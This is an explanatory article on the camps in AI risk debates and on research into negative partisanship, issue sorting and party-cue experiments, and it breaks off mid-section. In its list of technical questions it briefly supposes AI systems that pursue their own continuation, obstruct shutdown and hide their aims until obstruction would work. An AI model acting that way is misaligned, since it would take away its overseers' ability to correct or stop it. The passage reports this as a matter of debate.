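# Factional opposition and evidence in AI risk debates

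## Who are the camps in AI risk debates, and what do they disagree about?

Researchers, company heads, investors, campaigners and officials argue in public about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and observers often sort them into camps. A camp is a loose group whose members share concerns, venues and allies, and people can belong to one to varying degrees. People in the AI safety camp are mainly concerned that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. People in the AI ethics camp are mainly concerned with harms from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the power of the companies that build them. Accelerationists think that companies should develop AI faster and that restraint is more dangerous than speed.

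The camps disagree about what matters and what governments should do. They also disagree about how capable AI will become, how soon, and whether people will be able to control it. These are factual questions, so people's answers to them shouldn't depend much on who their friends and opponents are. It is hard to establish whether they do, partly because the camps also have real reasons to disagree.

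### The pause letter and the reply

Tension between the safety and ethics camps was several years old when an open letter brought it into the news in March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter's web page shows 31,810 signatures.

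The worries in the letter ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute also wanted audits, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real. The supporting research it cited included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

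Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, did not welcome the citation. They responded on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and noted that they had proposed these in 2021 (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. They wanted the debate to address the exploitation of workers and theft of data for the profit of a few firms, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

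In one paragraph of their reply, which Axbom (2023) reposted in full, the four wrote that they were "not surprised to see this type of letter from a longtermist organization". Longtermism is, loosely, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. The remark is about who sent the letter. A few lines later, the four object that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust the output of chatbots uncritically and shifts responsibility from the companies to the software. That objection would hold whoever had sent the letter. The text doesn't show whether the letter's source or this objection moved the writers more.

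People who saw no need to pause AI also criticized the letter. The AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, called the proposal "ill-advised" and took the attention it received as a "wake-up call" that doomsayers were better than optimists at shaping the story of AI. Gebru and her colleagues opposed the letter too, but did not share Ng's optimism about the industry.

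### Where the camps came from

The safety camp and the accelerationists partly share their origins. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen starts the history around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of techno-optimists who hoped to transcend human biological limits. (Justen works for a journalism centre whose funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major backer of AI safety.) A teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice there. In 1998 he wanted to reach the "Singularity", a transformation of the world through greater-than-human intelligence, as fast as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop.

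The forum LessWrong grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. A second strand came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can using reason and evidence, and that came to rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity's future. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was sceptical at first, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. But Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official grant area in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it.

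The camp's most quoted text is a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023).

AI ethics has a separate origin, which Justen dates to the mid-2010s, when researchers in universities and companies were studying fairness and bias. Justen highlights work from 2016 that revealed racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing. Gebru studied such biases at Google until the company fired her in 2020. The field built its own institutions, including the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AI Now Institute. Justen writes that the field merged over time into a wider left-leaning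 opposition to AI, whose members also object to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work. Bender and Alex Hanna, who belong to this camp, argue in Scientific American that the real threat is harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, not "the imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

The accelerationists were the last camp to adopt a name of their own. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, took shape on Twitter in 2022 around an anonymous account, BasedBeffJezos, whose owner argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours ever larger and smarter civilisations and that people should help this process along. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made a more practical argument, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and many other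 causes. He groups the ideas of the other two camps together, listing both "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) and "tech ethics" as labels for what he calls a demoralization campaign. By Justen's account, fewer people call themselves e/acc now than at the peak in 2024, and the outlook has become part of a "Tech Right" with influence in the Trump administration.

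### Why the debate has three sides

The LessWrong post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* argues that the AI risk debate confuses people because it has three sides, while most political disputes the public follows have two. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a similar "unhappy triangle". Any two of the camps can take the same side, depending on the question.

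| Claim | Camps that tend to accept it | Camp that tends to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous enough to need restraint | AI safety, AI ethics | Accelerationists |
| Extinction is not the pressing worry | AI ethics, accelerationists | AI safety |
| Progress towards human-level AI is fast | AI safety, accelerationists | AI ethics |

A Munk Debate in June 2023 illustrates the middle row. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist (not to be confused with the reply's Margaret Mitchell), argued against them. LeCun treated the dangers as engineering problems that people would solve on the way to enormous benefits. Mitchell doubted that AI could threaten humanity's existence in the near term and thought that disinformation and lost jobs deserved the attention instead.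 The post's author found both of them persuasive but could not reconcile their arguments, as one would expect when two people reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

People dispute the pairing of safety with acceleration most. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, thought it absurd until he read the philosopher Émile Torres. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of futurist movements running from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism, and Torres argues that both camps descend from it. On this view, safety advocates will join the race to build superintelligence as soon as they believe they can control it. Häggström grants that the heads of the leading labs give the theory some support, since they signed the extinction statement and race ahead anyway. But the claim of common descent is about where people come from and whether to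 trust them. The agreement in the last row of the table is a shared forecast about machines, which could be right or wrong regardless of its holders' backgrounds.

The shifting alliances reveal less about faction than it may seem. With three camps and a yes-or-no question, at least two camps have to agree, so the fact that the pairs change is more informative than any single alliance. On many questions a camp's two rivals oppose each other, so a person in that camp could not simply take the opposite side from both. This counts somewhat against the crudest explanation, in which dislike alone determines everyone's opinions. It does not rule out a subtler one, in which people oppose whichever rival bothers them most on each question.

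### Values, policies and technical questions

Some of the disagreement is about values. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, find mainly utilitarian aims in AI safety research, which seeks to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. In AI ethics they find egalitarian or prioritarian aims, which give special weight to the worst off. Andreessen starts instead from the view that "everything good is downstream of growth". Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about these values, without either being biased.

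Policy disagreements mix values with facts. Whether to pause training depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how likely it is, and what would be lost by pausing. Häggström thinks the main source of conflict between safety and ethics is also mixed. It is a fear, voiced mostly by ethics researchers, that talk of extinction takes attention and money from present harms. Whether it does is an empirical question, and he reports two early studies from 2023. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention to AI ethics and found that it had risen after the open letters of that spring. Friedrich ran an experiment in which people became more supportive of work on ethics problems after reading about AI safety concerns. Neither study is conclusive, since much else happened in AI in 2023, but they make it hard to be certain that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from present harms.

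Then there are the technical questions, which have answers even though nobody yet knows them all. Five matter most for telling evidence from faction.

1. Can present methods, chiefly the training of ever larger neural networks, reach human-level AI? In a survey that Brookings cites, from March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. That is a record of expert opinion well over a year old, in a field where a year is a long time.

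2. How fast will progress be? Häggström notes that the most respected forecast of 2020 had a median about three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to single-digit years. Much turns on how far AI can speed up AI research, which Toner (2025), in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, treats as an open question of its own.

3. Will AI systems develop drives of their own, or remain tools? Safety researchers often appeal to "instrumental convergence": almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and gathers resources, so a capable enough system would tend to pursue those things whatever its builders wanted. Gebru and her co-authors regard such talk as a mistake about agency.

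4. Can people switch the systems off? If a system pursues its own continuation it may obstruct a shutdown, and it may hide its aims until obstruction would work. Those who expect AI to remain a tool see little here to worry about.

5. Do open-weight models add much danger? These are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, so that a developer cannot recall them. Accelerationists suspect that "safety" is a pretext for rules that would protect large firms from open competitors.

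The questions are linked. Someone who doubts that present methods will get far has less reason to worry about shutdown. Bristow and colleagues suggest that disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the root differences between the safety and ethics camps, and that it leads to their disputes over urgency, resources and regulation. It also leads to doubts about good faith, because someone who thinks a rogue AI is next to impossible may well question the motives of people who warn of one.

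### People who fit no camp

All of this makes the camps sound tidier than they are. Bristow and colleagues wrote their paper as a warning against the two-camp picture of ethics versus safety, which they call a stereotype and describe only in order to take apart. The topic was touchy enough that they withheld some of their references and thanked nobody by name. They accept that the groups differ in values, in academic culture and in their estimates of the risk. But they also find that both want stronger regulation, distrust companies' promises of responsibility, and support many of the same proposals. (They go on to suggest ways of bridging the divide.)

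Their main point is that people disagree on many questions at once. Besides the technical questions above, they list whether intelligence can be quantified, whether generative AI is a step change, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic, whether those companies benefit from talk of extinction, and how much say anyone has over the direction of technology. Positions on these may correlate with camp, but plenty of people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. They cite Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen as examples. Adding a third camp accounts for both, since Häggström classes them as accelerationists.

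Some people don't fit neatly into one camp. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have endorsed the warning about extinction while building the systems it concerns. A commenter on *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* thought Bengio was worried about both extinction and the power of AI companies, which puts him in two camps. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser quoted by VentureBeat, endorsed the view that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both need urgent attention. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a well-known thesis that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, but Justen observes that they have no tribe.

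Such people are useful to anyone studying factions because their opinions on one question do not follow from their opinions on another. How common they are and how hostile the camps are to each other are both empirical questions.

### The factional hypothesis

A correlation between people's views and their camps is not in itself a sign of bias. People may join a camp because of what they already believe. Much of the safety camp gathered around Yudkowsky's new view after he had changed his mind. Members of a camp also read the same papers and may learn the same true things from them.

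The factional hypothesis is a stronger claim, that a person's view on a technical question would be different if the camps had taken different sides on it and the evidence were the same. It can be true of some people and not others, or of one person on only one question. Suppose accelerationists had come to see open-weight models as a threat and the safety camp had supported them, with every experiment and argument about the models unchanged. If a safety researcher would then rate the models as less dangerous than she does today, the hypothesis is true of her on that question, and the difference between the two ratings is the size of the factional effect.

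## What are negative partisanship and issue sorting, and how strong are they among voters?

Two ideas from research on voters bear on the factional hypothesis. Negative partisanship means taking political positions or sides mainly out of dislike for an opposing group. Issue sorting happens when opinions on separate questions come to line up with group membership. Political scientists have decades of surveys on how Americans feel about the Democratic and Republican parties. They also run experiments in which they tell some people that their party backs a policy and others that it opposes the same policy. This is close to rerunning a debate with the sides switched, which nobody can do with the debate over open-weight models.

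People often confuse negative partisanship and issue sorting with "polarization", a word that has two meanings. Opinion polarization means that opinions on one question move towards opposite extremes. Affective polarization is the gap between warmth towards one's own group and coldness towards the opposing group. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a voter may loathe the other party and still work out her view of tax policy for herself. Her dislike adds to affective polarization, but her view of taxes is not an example of negative partisanship.

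### How sorting works

Suppose 100 people belong to two groups of 50, A and B, and answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether to build a bridge and whether to lengthen the school day. At first, half of each group says yes to each question, and 25 people hold each of the four possible pairs of answers. Then, on each question, 20 people in group A switch from no to yes and 20 in group B switch from yes to no.

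| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in group A, on each question | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Yes in group B, on each question | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Yes among all 100 people | 50 | 50 |
| People who give the same answer to both questions | 50 | 80 |
| Correlation between group and answer | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correlation between the two answers | 0 | 0.6 |

When the groups are equal in size and the whole population splits evenly on each question, the correlation between group and answer is the share of yes answers in A minus the share in B, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The table assumes that 40 people in A answer yes to both questions, 40 in B answer no to both, and the other 20 give one of each. The correlation between the two answers is the share of people who answer both questions alike minus the share who do not, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. People's answers about the bridge now predict their answers about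 the school day fairly well, although the two issues are unrelated.

This sorting doesn't show up in the totals, because each question still splits 50-50. Nor has anyone become more extreme. If everyone had started at 3 or 5 on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral, everyone would still be at 3 or 5. Opinion can also polarize sharply without sorting. If all 100 people had instead hardened their original opinions to 1 or 7, the correlation with group would have stayed at zero.

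People can also sort themselves by changing groups and keeping their opinions, but this has a limit. If the same 100 people only swapped places between two groups of 50, the correlations on the two questions could average at most 0.5, because half of the people answer yes to one question and no to the other, so they fit neither group well. Reaching 0.8 requires some people to change their opinions.

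Researchers measure sorting in two ways, by correlating opinions with party and by correlating opinions with one another. Macy, Deri and colleagues note in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019) that party sorting and partisan dislike have risen sharply in the United States, while the distribution of opinion on most issues still has a single peak. Matthew Levendusky argued in *The Partisan Sort* (2009) that voters brought their ideology and party into line after party leaders had moved apart, more often by changing their ideology than their party.

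Lilliana Mason studied the sorting of identities, meaning whether someone who calls herself a Republican also calls herself a conservative. *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) summarizes her work as showing that strong partisans whose ideology is moderate or mixed are much less hostile to the other party than those whose identities all align.

### How much do voters dislike the other party?

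Researchers usually measure dislike with the feeling thermometer, on which people rate a group from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), with 50 as neutral. In *The rise of negative partisanship and the nationalization of U.S. elections*, Abramowitz and Webster (2016) used these ratings from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Between 1980 and 2012, the gap between voters' ratings of the two parties grew entirely because they felt colder towards the opposing party. Their average rating of their own party barely moved, from 72 to 70, while their rating of the opposing party fell from 45 to 30. The share who rated the opposing party at 30 or lower rose from 27% to 56%.

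The evidence so far shows only affective polarization. To show negative partisanship, Abramowitz and Webster had to connect the dislike with behavior. They used consistent loyalty, meaning a vote for one's own party for president, House and Senate in the same election. Its average correlation was −0.32 with ratings of the opposing party, 0.22 with ratings of one's own party, and 0.20 with strength of party identification. They also ran a regression on the 2008 and 2012 elections that held the other factors constant. Its coefficients imply that rating the opposing party ten degrees colder multiplied the odds of loyal voting by about 1.55, and rating one's own party ten degrees warmer multiplied them by about 1.3.

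This would explain why party supporters voted so loyally in 2012 even though fewer voters identified with a party, since a voter can refuse a party's label and still vote against its rival every time. Only 63% of voters that year identified with either party when first asked, the lowest share in the history of the survey. Yet 81% of party supporters (including independents who leaned towards a party) voted loyally across all three races, compared with between 55% and 63% from 1972 to 1988.

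The evidence concerns votes, which are a limited guide to opinions because in a two-party election a vote against one side is normally a vote for the other, whatever the voter thinks about the issues. It also can't show that dislike came first, since people may dislike a party because they object to its policies. *Policy basis of group sentiments* reports tests across several social groups and issues, which suggest that people's liking for a group depends partly on whether they share its policy views.

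In Bankert and Zingher's August 2024 survey of 1,003 Americans, partisans gave the other side an average of 24 degrees. That is colder than the 30 degrees recorded in 2012, but the two figures are not strictly comparable. Abramowitz and Webster used face-to-face interviews for 2012, and people express more negative views when they fill in a survey themselves, as the political science site Good Authority points out. The question's wording also matters. According to *Who Do You Loathe?*, ratings of a party mostly capture feelings about the party and its leaders, and greatly exaggerate how much people dislike its ordinary supporters. Fiorina has complained more generally of a "chasm" between such data and the talk of hatred that researchers base on them, and quotes Abramowitz and Webster as an example.

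Coldness toward the other party did not always come with a strong wish to avoid its supporters either. Bankert and Zingher measured that wish on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strongest, and found an average of only 0.36. Strength of attachment to one's own party was also only weakly related to hostility toward the other. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 across three measures of hostility, so attachment accounted for about 2% of the variation at most. In the national election surveys the correlation was higher, but still only 0.31 in 2024.

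### Dislike of the other side or loyalty to one's own?

In *What Do We Mean by Negative Partisanship?*, Lelkes points out that researchers use the term in two ways. Some mean that dislike of the other party predicts behaviour better than warmth towards one's own, the claim Abramowitz and Webster tested. Others mean an identity based on not belonging to the other party, as when someone is a Democrat chiefly because she is not a Republican. A person can strongly dislike the other party without having this kind of identity.

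Lee, Lelkes and colleagues (2022), in *Negative partisanship is not more prevalent than positive partisanship*, measured partisan identity directly by asking partisans how far they agreed with positive statements, such as "When I talk about this party, I say 'we' instead of 'them'", and with negative ones about enjoying criticism of the other party. Good Authority reports that 51% scored higher on positive partisanship, 35% scored higher on negative partisanship and 15% scored the same on both. But those who only leaned towards a party were more negative than positive in their partisanship. Answers to these questions were only weakly related to thermometer ratings of the other party.

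Lee and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their feelings. Participants received tokens and joined a team from their own party. They could keep the tokens, give them to a fund that helped their team, or give them to a fund that helped their team and took tokens from the other team. They preferred the harmless fund when the other team also belonged to their party, but gave slightly more to the harmful fund when that team belonged to the opposing party. Across the experiments, the desire to help one's own side was about as strong as the desire to hurt the other.

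These results are consistent with the thermometer trend, because a person can like her own party as much as ever and dislike the other one more than before. That growing dislike can change how she votes without becoming the main reason she belongs to her party. Although a large minority of Americans fit the negative description better than the positive one, most do not, so the results count against treating every partisan opinion as an act of hostility.

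### Party endorsements and policy content

Surveys can show that opinions correlate with party, but testing whether the party causes the opinions requires an experiment with group cues, which tell people which group or leader holds a position without giving reasons for it. In the best-known experiments, reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen asked students with strong political views to read what looked like a newspaper report on a proposed welfare programme.

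Cohen wrote two versions of the programme. The generous one paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and a guaranteed job when benefits ended. The stringent one paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half and offered little else. Almost no real American programme was as generous as the first or as stringent as the second. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, and the other half read the reverse. All the students then rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

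| Programme and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals liked a stringent programme backed by Democrats much better than a generous one backed by Republicans, and conservatives did the opposite. In a follow-up with 54 liberal students, those given no information about the parties rated the generous programme higher, at 4.75 against 3.31, so they could tell the two apart. The others read about either a stringent programme with Democratic support or a generous one with Republican support, and they rated the stringent programme higher, at 5.00 against 3.20. In a third experiment, conservatives saw both programmes side by side and showed the same kind of reversal.

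In the third experiment, students who knew the parties' positions remembered as many details of the programmes as students who did not, so laziness doesn't seem to explain the effect. In a fourth, Cohen traced it to what people assumed the programme would do and which moral values they thought it served. An endorsement can therefore alter beliefs about facts, which matters for disputes over technical questions. The students did not notice their party's influence. In the first experiment, they rated the influence of the typical partisan's beliefs on their attitude at 3.25 out of 7, and that of the proposal's details at 5.71.

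The samples were small (the first experiment used 72 students' answers), and Cohen picked people with strong partisan leanings. Most of the reports also quoted politicians giving reasons, so that some of the effect may have come from the arguments. To check, Cohen ran a further experiment with 29 liberals and no quotations. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous programme lowered its rating from 5.20 to 4.07, a smaller but still clear drop. (Following a trusted party in this way need not be irrational.)

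Cohen's reports nearly always gave both parties' positions at once, so they couldn't show whether a liberal who turned against the Republican programme was following Democrats or acting out of dislike for Republicans. Stephen Nicholson separated the two in *Polarizing Cues* (2012), using survey experiments from the 2008 presidential election. He told some people that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a policy and compared their answers with those of people who weren't told this. An endorsement from their own party's candidate did not persuade people, but one from the opposing candidate pushed them away from the policy. In a similar experiment, hearing that George W. Bush supported a policy turned Democrats against it but did not win over Republicans.

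Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found plenty of positive loyalty in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same issues, so they could tell some people that he supported the liberal position, tell others that he supported the conservative one, and tell the rest nothing about him. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to follow him in either direction. So were self-described conservatives, whom one might have expected to resist the liberal positions.

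It is hard to tell from these experiments whether attraction or repulsion is usually stronger, because they involve different leaders and years. A voter who hears only that Obama supports a bill may also infer that her own party opposes it, in which case the apparent repulsion is partly loyalty to her party. *Updating amidst Disagreement* suggests that this inference matters. When people know their own party's view and can answer on a continuous scale, they also give some weight to the other party's position, which can moderate their views.

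Knowledge of a policy also affects how closely people follow their party. In research described by LSE (2019), Democrats supported either sales taxes or income taxes, depending on which their party favored, until the researchers told them that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they fall hardest on the poor. Party cues also had less influence when a policy was plainly liberal or conservative. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and McKay (2026) ran two large experiments that separated the effect of knowledge from that of effort. Information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but making people think harder did not. The finding on effort fits Cohen's students, who were attentive but thoroughly partisan, although they followed their party even with policy details in front of them. According to a summary in the NOMIS Foundation's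 *Policy over party*, some people may use the details to judge a policy on its merits, while others may use them to guess what their group would think.

### Could the parties have taken opposite sides?

Endorsement experiments start with a party that already has a position, so they don't explain how the party came to hold it or why it holds a particular combination of positions on unrelated questions. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Macy and colleagues quote, wondered why people's beliefs about sex should predict their beliefs about the size of the military. One answer is that both beliefs come from the same deep values. Macy and colleagues tested another explanation, that the combination arises partly by chance, depending on who spoke first.

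Researchers recruited 2,271 Democrats and Republicans for an online survey on 20 unfamiliar issues, including robot lawyers, licensed jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They chose issues on which the parties had little existing disagreement. They randomly assigned each participant to one of ten separate "worlds", without telling participants that the other worlds existed. In two worlds, people answered independently. In the other eight, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and this information was updated after every answer in that world.

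Social influence made the parties disagree more. Among people with a strong party identity, the average gap between the proportions of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with an item was 0.29 in the influenced worlds and about 0.1 in the independent ones. One might have expected this from Cohen. More surprisingly, on 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was more likely to disagree in another. For any two influenced worlds and any issue, the chance that the parties had swapped sides was 49%, about the same as a coin toss.

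The first ten people to answer had a large influence on the outcome. Their party alignment on an issue correlated at 0.67 with the alignment of everyone who answered later in that world. Alignment in the independent worlds, which reflects the issue's own appeal to each party, correlated with the outcomes at only 0.18.

Which opinions went together varied just as haphazardly between worlds. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to doubt that life would be better in 100 years (a correlation of −0.23), and in another they tended to expect it (0.20). On average, the correlations among opinions in one world explained 3% of the variation in the same correlations in another. Someone who saw only one of these worlds could easily have made up a reason why Democrats held the two opinions together.

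A second experiment, with 2,310 people, had weaker results. Macy and colleagues made the survey a game with a $100 prize for predicting which party would be more likely to agree, and asked participants to think about possible reasons before giving their own opinion. They expected participants to influence one another more, but participants attended more to each issue's natural appeal, and the independent worlds now predicted the outcomes better (0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). Chance apparently matters less when people stop to consider why a party would hold a view.

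The design favoured accidents in other ways too. Macy and colleagues picked issues with little natural appeal to either party, and they began the opinion question with "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". They also told people which party was ahead but not by how much, which makes an early lead hard to reverse. But the experiment had no friends, news reports or campaigns to reinforce a trend. The experiments show that a large, stable-looking disagreement between parties can arise without strong religious or ideological commitments, and that the size of a disagreement is no evidence that it rests on them. Macy and colleagues do not suggest that views on abortion are an accident, since such commitments obviously shape them.

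### Climate change

Climate change is the best-studied case of sorting on a scientific question. Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. One familiar explanation is that they learned this scepticism from conservative politicians and organizations. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether Republicans were instead reacting against Democrats who spoke up for the science.

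Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014. They used automated text analysis to track news coverage over the same years, including messages from each party's politicians, and checked which parts of it moved with scepticism. Scepticism moved with cues from party leaders, and most of all with cues from Democrats, even among Republican voters alone. Because a time series can't rule out a third cause, they also ran an experiment that gave party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited online. They conclude that Democratic leaders' messages caused a backlash.

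If they are right, this is negative partisanship about a factual matter, and the people trying hardest to convey the evidence made some listeners less likely to accept it. But Democrats who talk about warming usually also propose taxes and regulations, so Republicans may have been reacting to those proposals as well as to the messengers. In either case, their doubts would have come from something other than the climate evidence.

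*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two issues on which American conservatives are more sceptical than others. Their doubts about climate change rise with exposure to the news and vary with political messages over time, between countries and in experiments. Their doubts about evolution are unrelated to how much political discussion they follow. Political leaders therefore seem to have produced much of the link between conservatism and doubt about climate change, but little of the link with doubt about evolution. A survey that measured only party and opinion would not show this difference.

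### Arguments still move partisans

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested whether partisans stop listening once they know where their side stands, as all these experiments may suggest. The study used 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some people read a message that opposed the position of their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, and the researchers varied whether they were also told that position. If partisans do stop listening, the message should have had less effect on those who knew that their leader disagreed with it.

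Knowing the leader's position moved people towards the leader, as in the earlier experiments, but the argument moved them just as far in its own direction as it did when they didn't know that position. In *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researchers describe the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence that people combined. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results, which held up under several further checks.

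Suppose that an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and a party leader's opposition lowers it by 6. Someone exposed to both ends up 2 points lower, but would have ended up 6 points lower without the argument. An observer who sees only the 2-point drop might wrongly conclude that the argument failed or backfired. Voters in two parties could respond equally well to every argument and still stay far apart if their leaders kept pulling them in opposite directions.

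The persuasive effects were small, and the leaders' positions came without the justifications that partisan media usually attach to them. A leader who also argues that the other side's evidence is worthless might make people less responsive to it. This is still the most direct test of whether loyalty stops people from responding to evidence, and it found that loyalty did not do so on ordinary policy issues. Tappin and colleagues also found, as Cohen had, that endorsements shift opinions. But a strong group effect on someone's opinion does not mean that arguing with her is useless.

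### From voters to experts

The percentages above should not be applied to AI researchers. They come from a country with two parties, regular elections and well-known leaders, and most describe people who had little reason to think about the issue before someone asked them about it. Small communities are also hard to measure. With 40 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 between camp and opinion is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.56.

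Some of the psychology should still carry over to AI risk debates. People favour their own group even without parties or elections, and in classic experiments trivial groupings were enough. Bankert and Zingher draw on the psychologist Marilynn Brewer, who found that hostility to another group typically requires a perceived threat, competition for status or a belief that one side's gain is the other's loss. Ethics researchers who fear that talk of extinction takes attention and money from work on present harms hold this last belief about the safety camp, whether or not it is true.

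Dislike works differently among three camps than in an American election, where a voter who strongly dislikes one of the two parties has only one other to choose. Abramowitz and Webster mention research in Canada, where people who disliked one of the three major parties were less likely to vote for it but still had two others to choose from. By analogy, an AI ethics researcher who dislikes the safety camp has a reason to avoid its positions but not to adopt the accelerationists'. Dislike could shape technical opinions most on yes-or-no questions, such as whether present methods can reach human-level AI, because rejecting one answer leaves only the other.

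Expertise may or may not make AI researchers less likely to follow their faction. Researchers know far more about AI than voters know about welfare programmes, and information about a policy weakens party cues. But the fact that sales taxes are regressive more or less settled the matter for many Democrats, and no comparable fact is available yet about whether AI systems will develop drives of their own. Cohen expected cues to matter most where the merits are ambiguous and the group seems relevant to the question, and both conditions hold in AI risk debates. He also found that students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as readily as other students did, though students' ratings of their own knowledge are weak evidence about how professional researchers behave.

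Researchers in a small field also talk to one another constantly. Macy and colleagues did not let their participants do this, and thought it would have made social influence much stronger. A few prominent people can speak first on a new question, and everyone else will know what they said. In this respect AI researchers resemble party leaders more than voters, since they produce cues as well as receive them.

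Correlation among opinions is the measure that applies least well to AI debates. Pinker's example is puzzling because sex and military spending have no obvious connection, but questions about AI are often connected. People who doubt present methods would tend not to worry about shutdown even if there were no camps.

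## Can people who reason well still end up in opposed factions?

The experiments on voters show that a group can change its members' opinions, but not that every link between group and opinion arises that way. Philosophers have worked out several ways that people who judge evidence carefully and feel no loyalty to anyone can still end up in opposed factions. Some of these leave people with well-founded opinions, while others leave a whole community further from the truth even though none of its members has done anything obviously wrong.

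### Four innocent explanations

The simplest explanation is selection: people join the camp whose views they already hold. A researcher who comes to think that AI could escape human control will look for colleagues who study the problem, and will mostly find them in the safety camp. Selection can produce a strong link between camp and opinion on the question that made people join. It is worse at explaining why opinions on unrelated questions go together. People keep their opinions when they change camps, so the correlation between two opinions across the whole population does not change.

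The correlation between people's answers can change if some people leave the debate, even if nobody changes their mind. Take again the 100 people who were asked about a bridge and the school day, when 25 of them still held each of the four possible pairs of answers. Suppose that 15 of the 25 people with each mixed pair, yes to one question and no to the other, find no camp that suits them and stop taking part. Of the 70 who remain, 50 answer both questions alike and 20 do not, so the correlation rises from 0 to (50 − 20)/70, or about 0.43. Anyone who studies only the best-known people in the AI debate could find a pattern like this.

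A shared premise can also link conclusions that look unrelated. Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, points out that a low opinion of scientific institutions could lead someone to doubt both climate science and vaccines.

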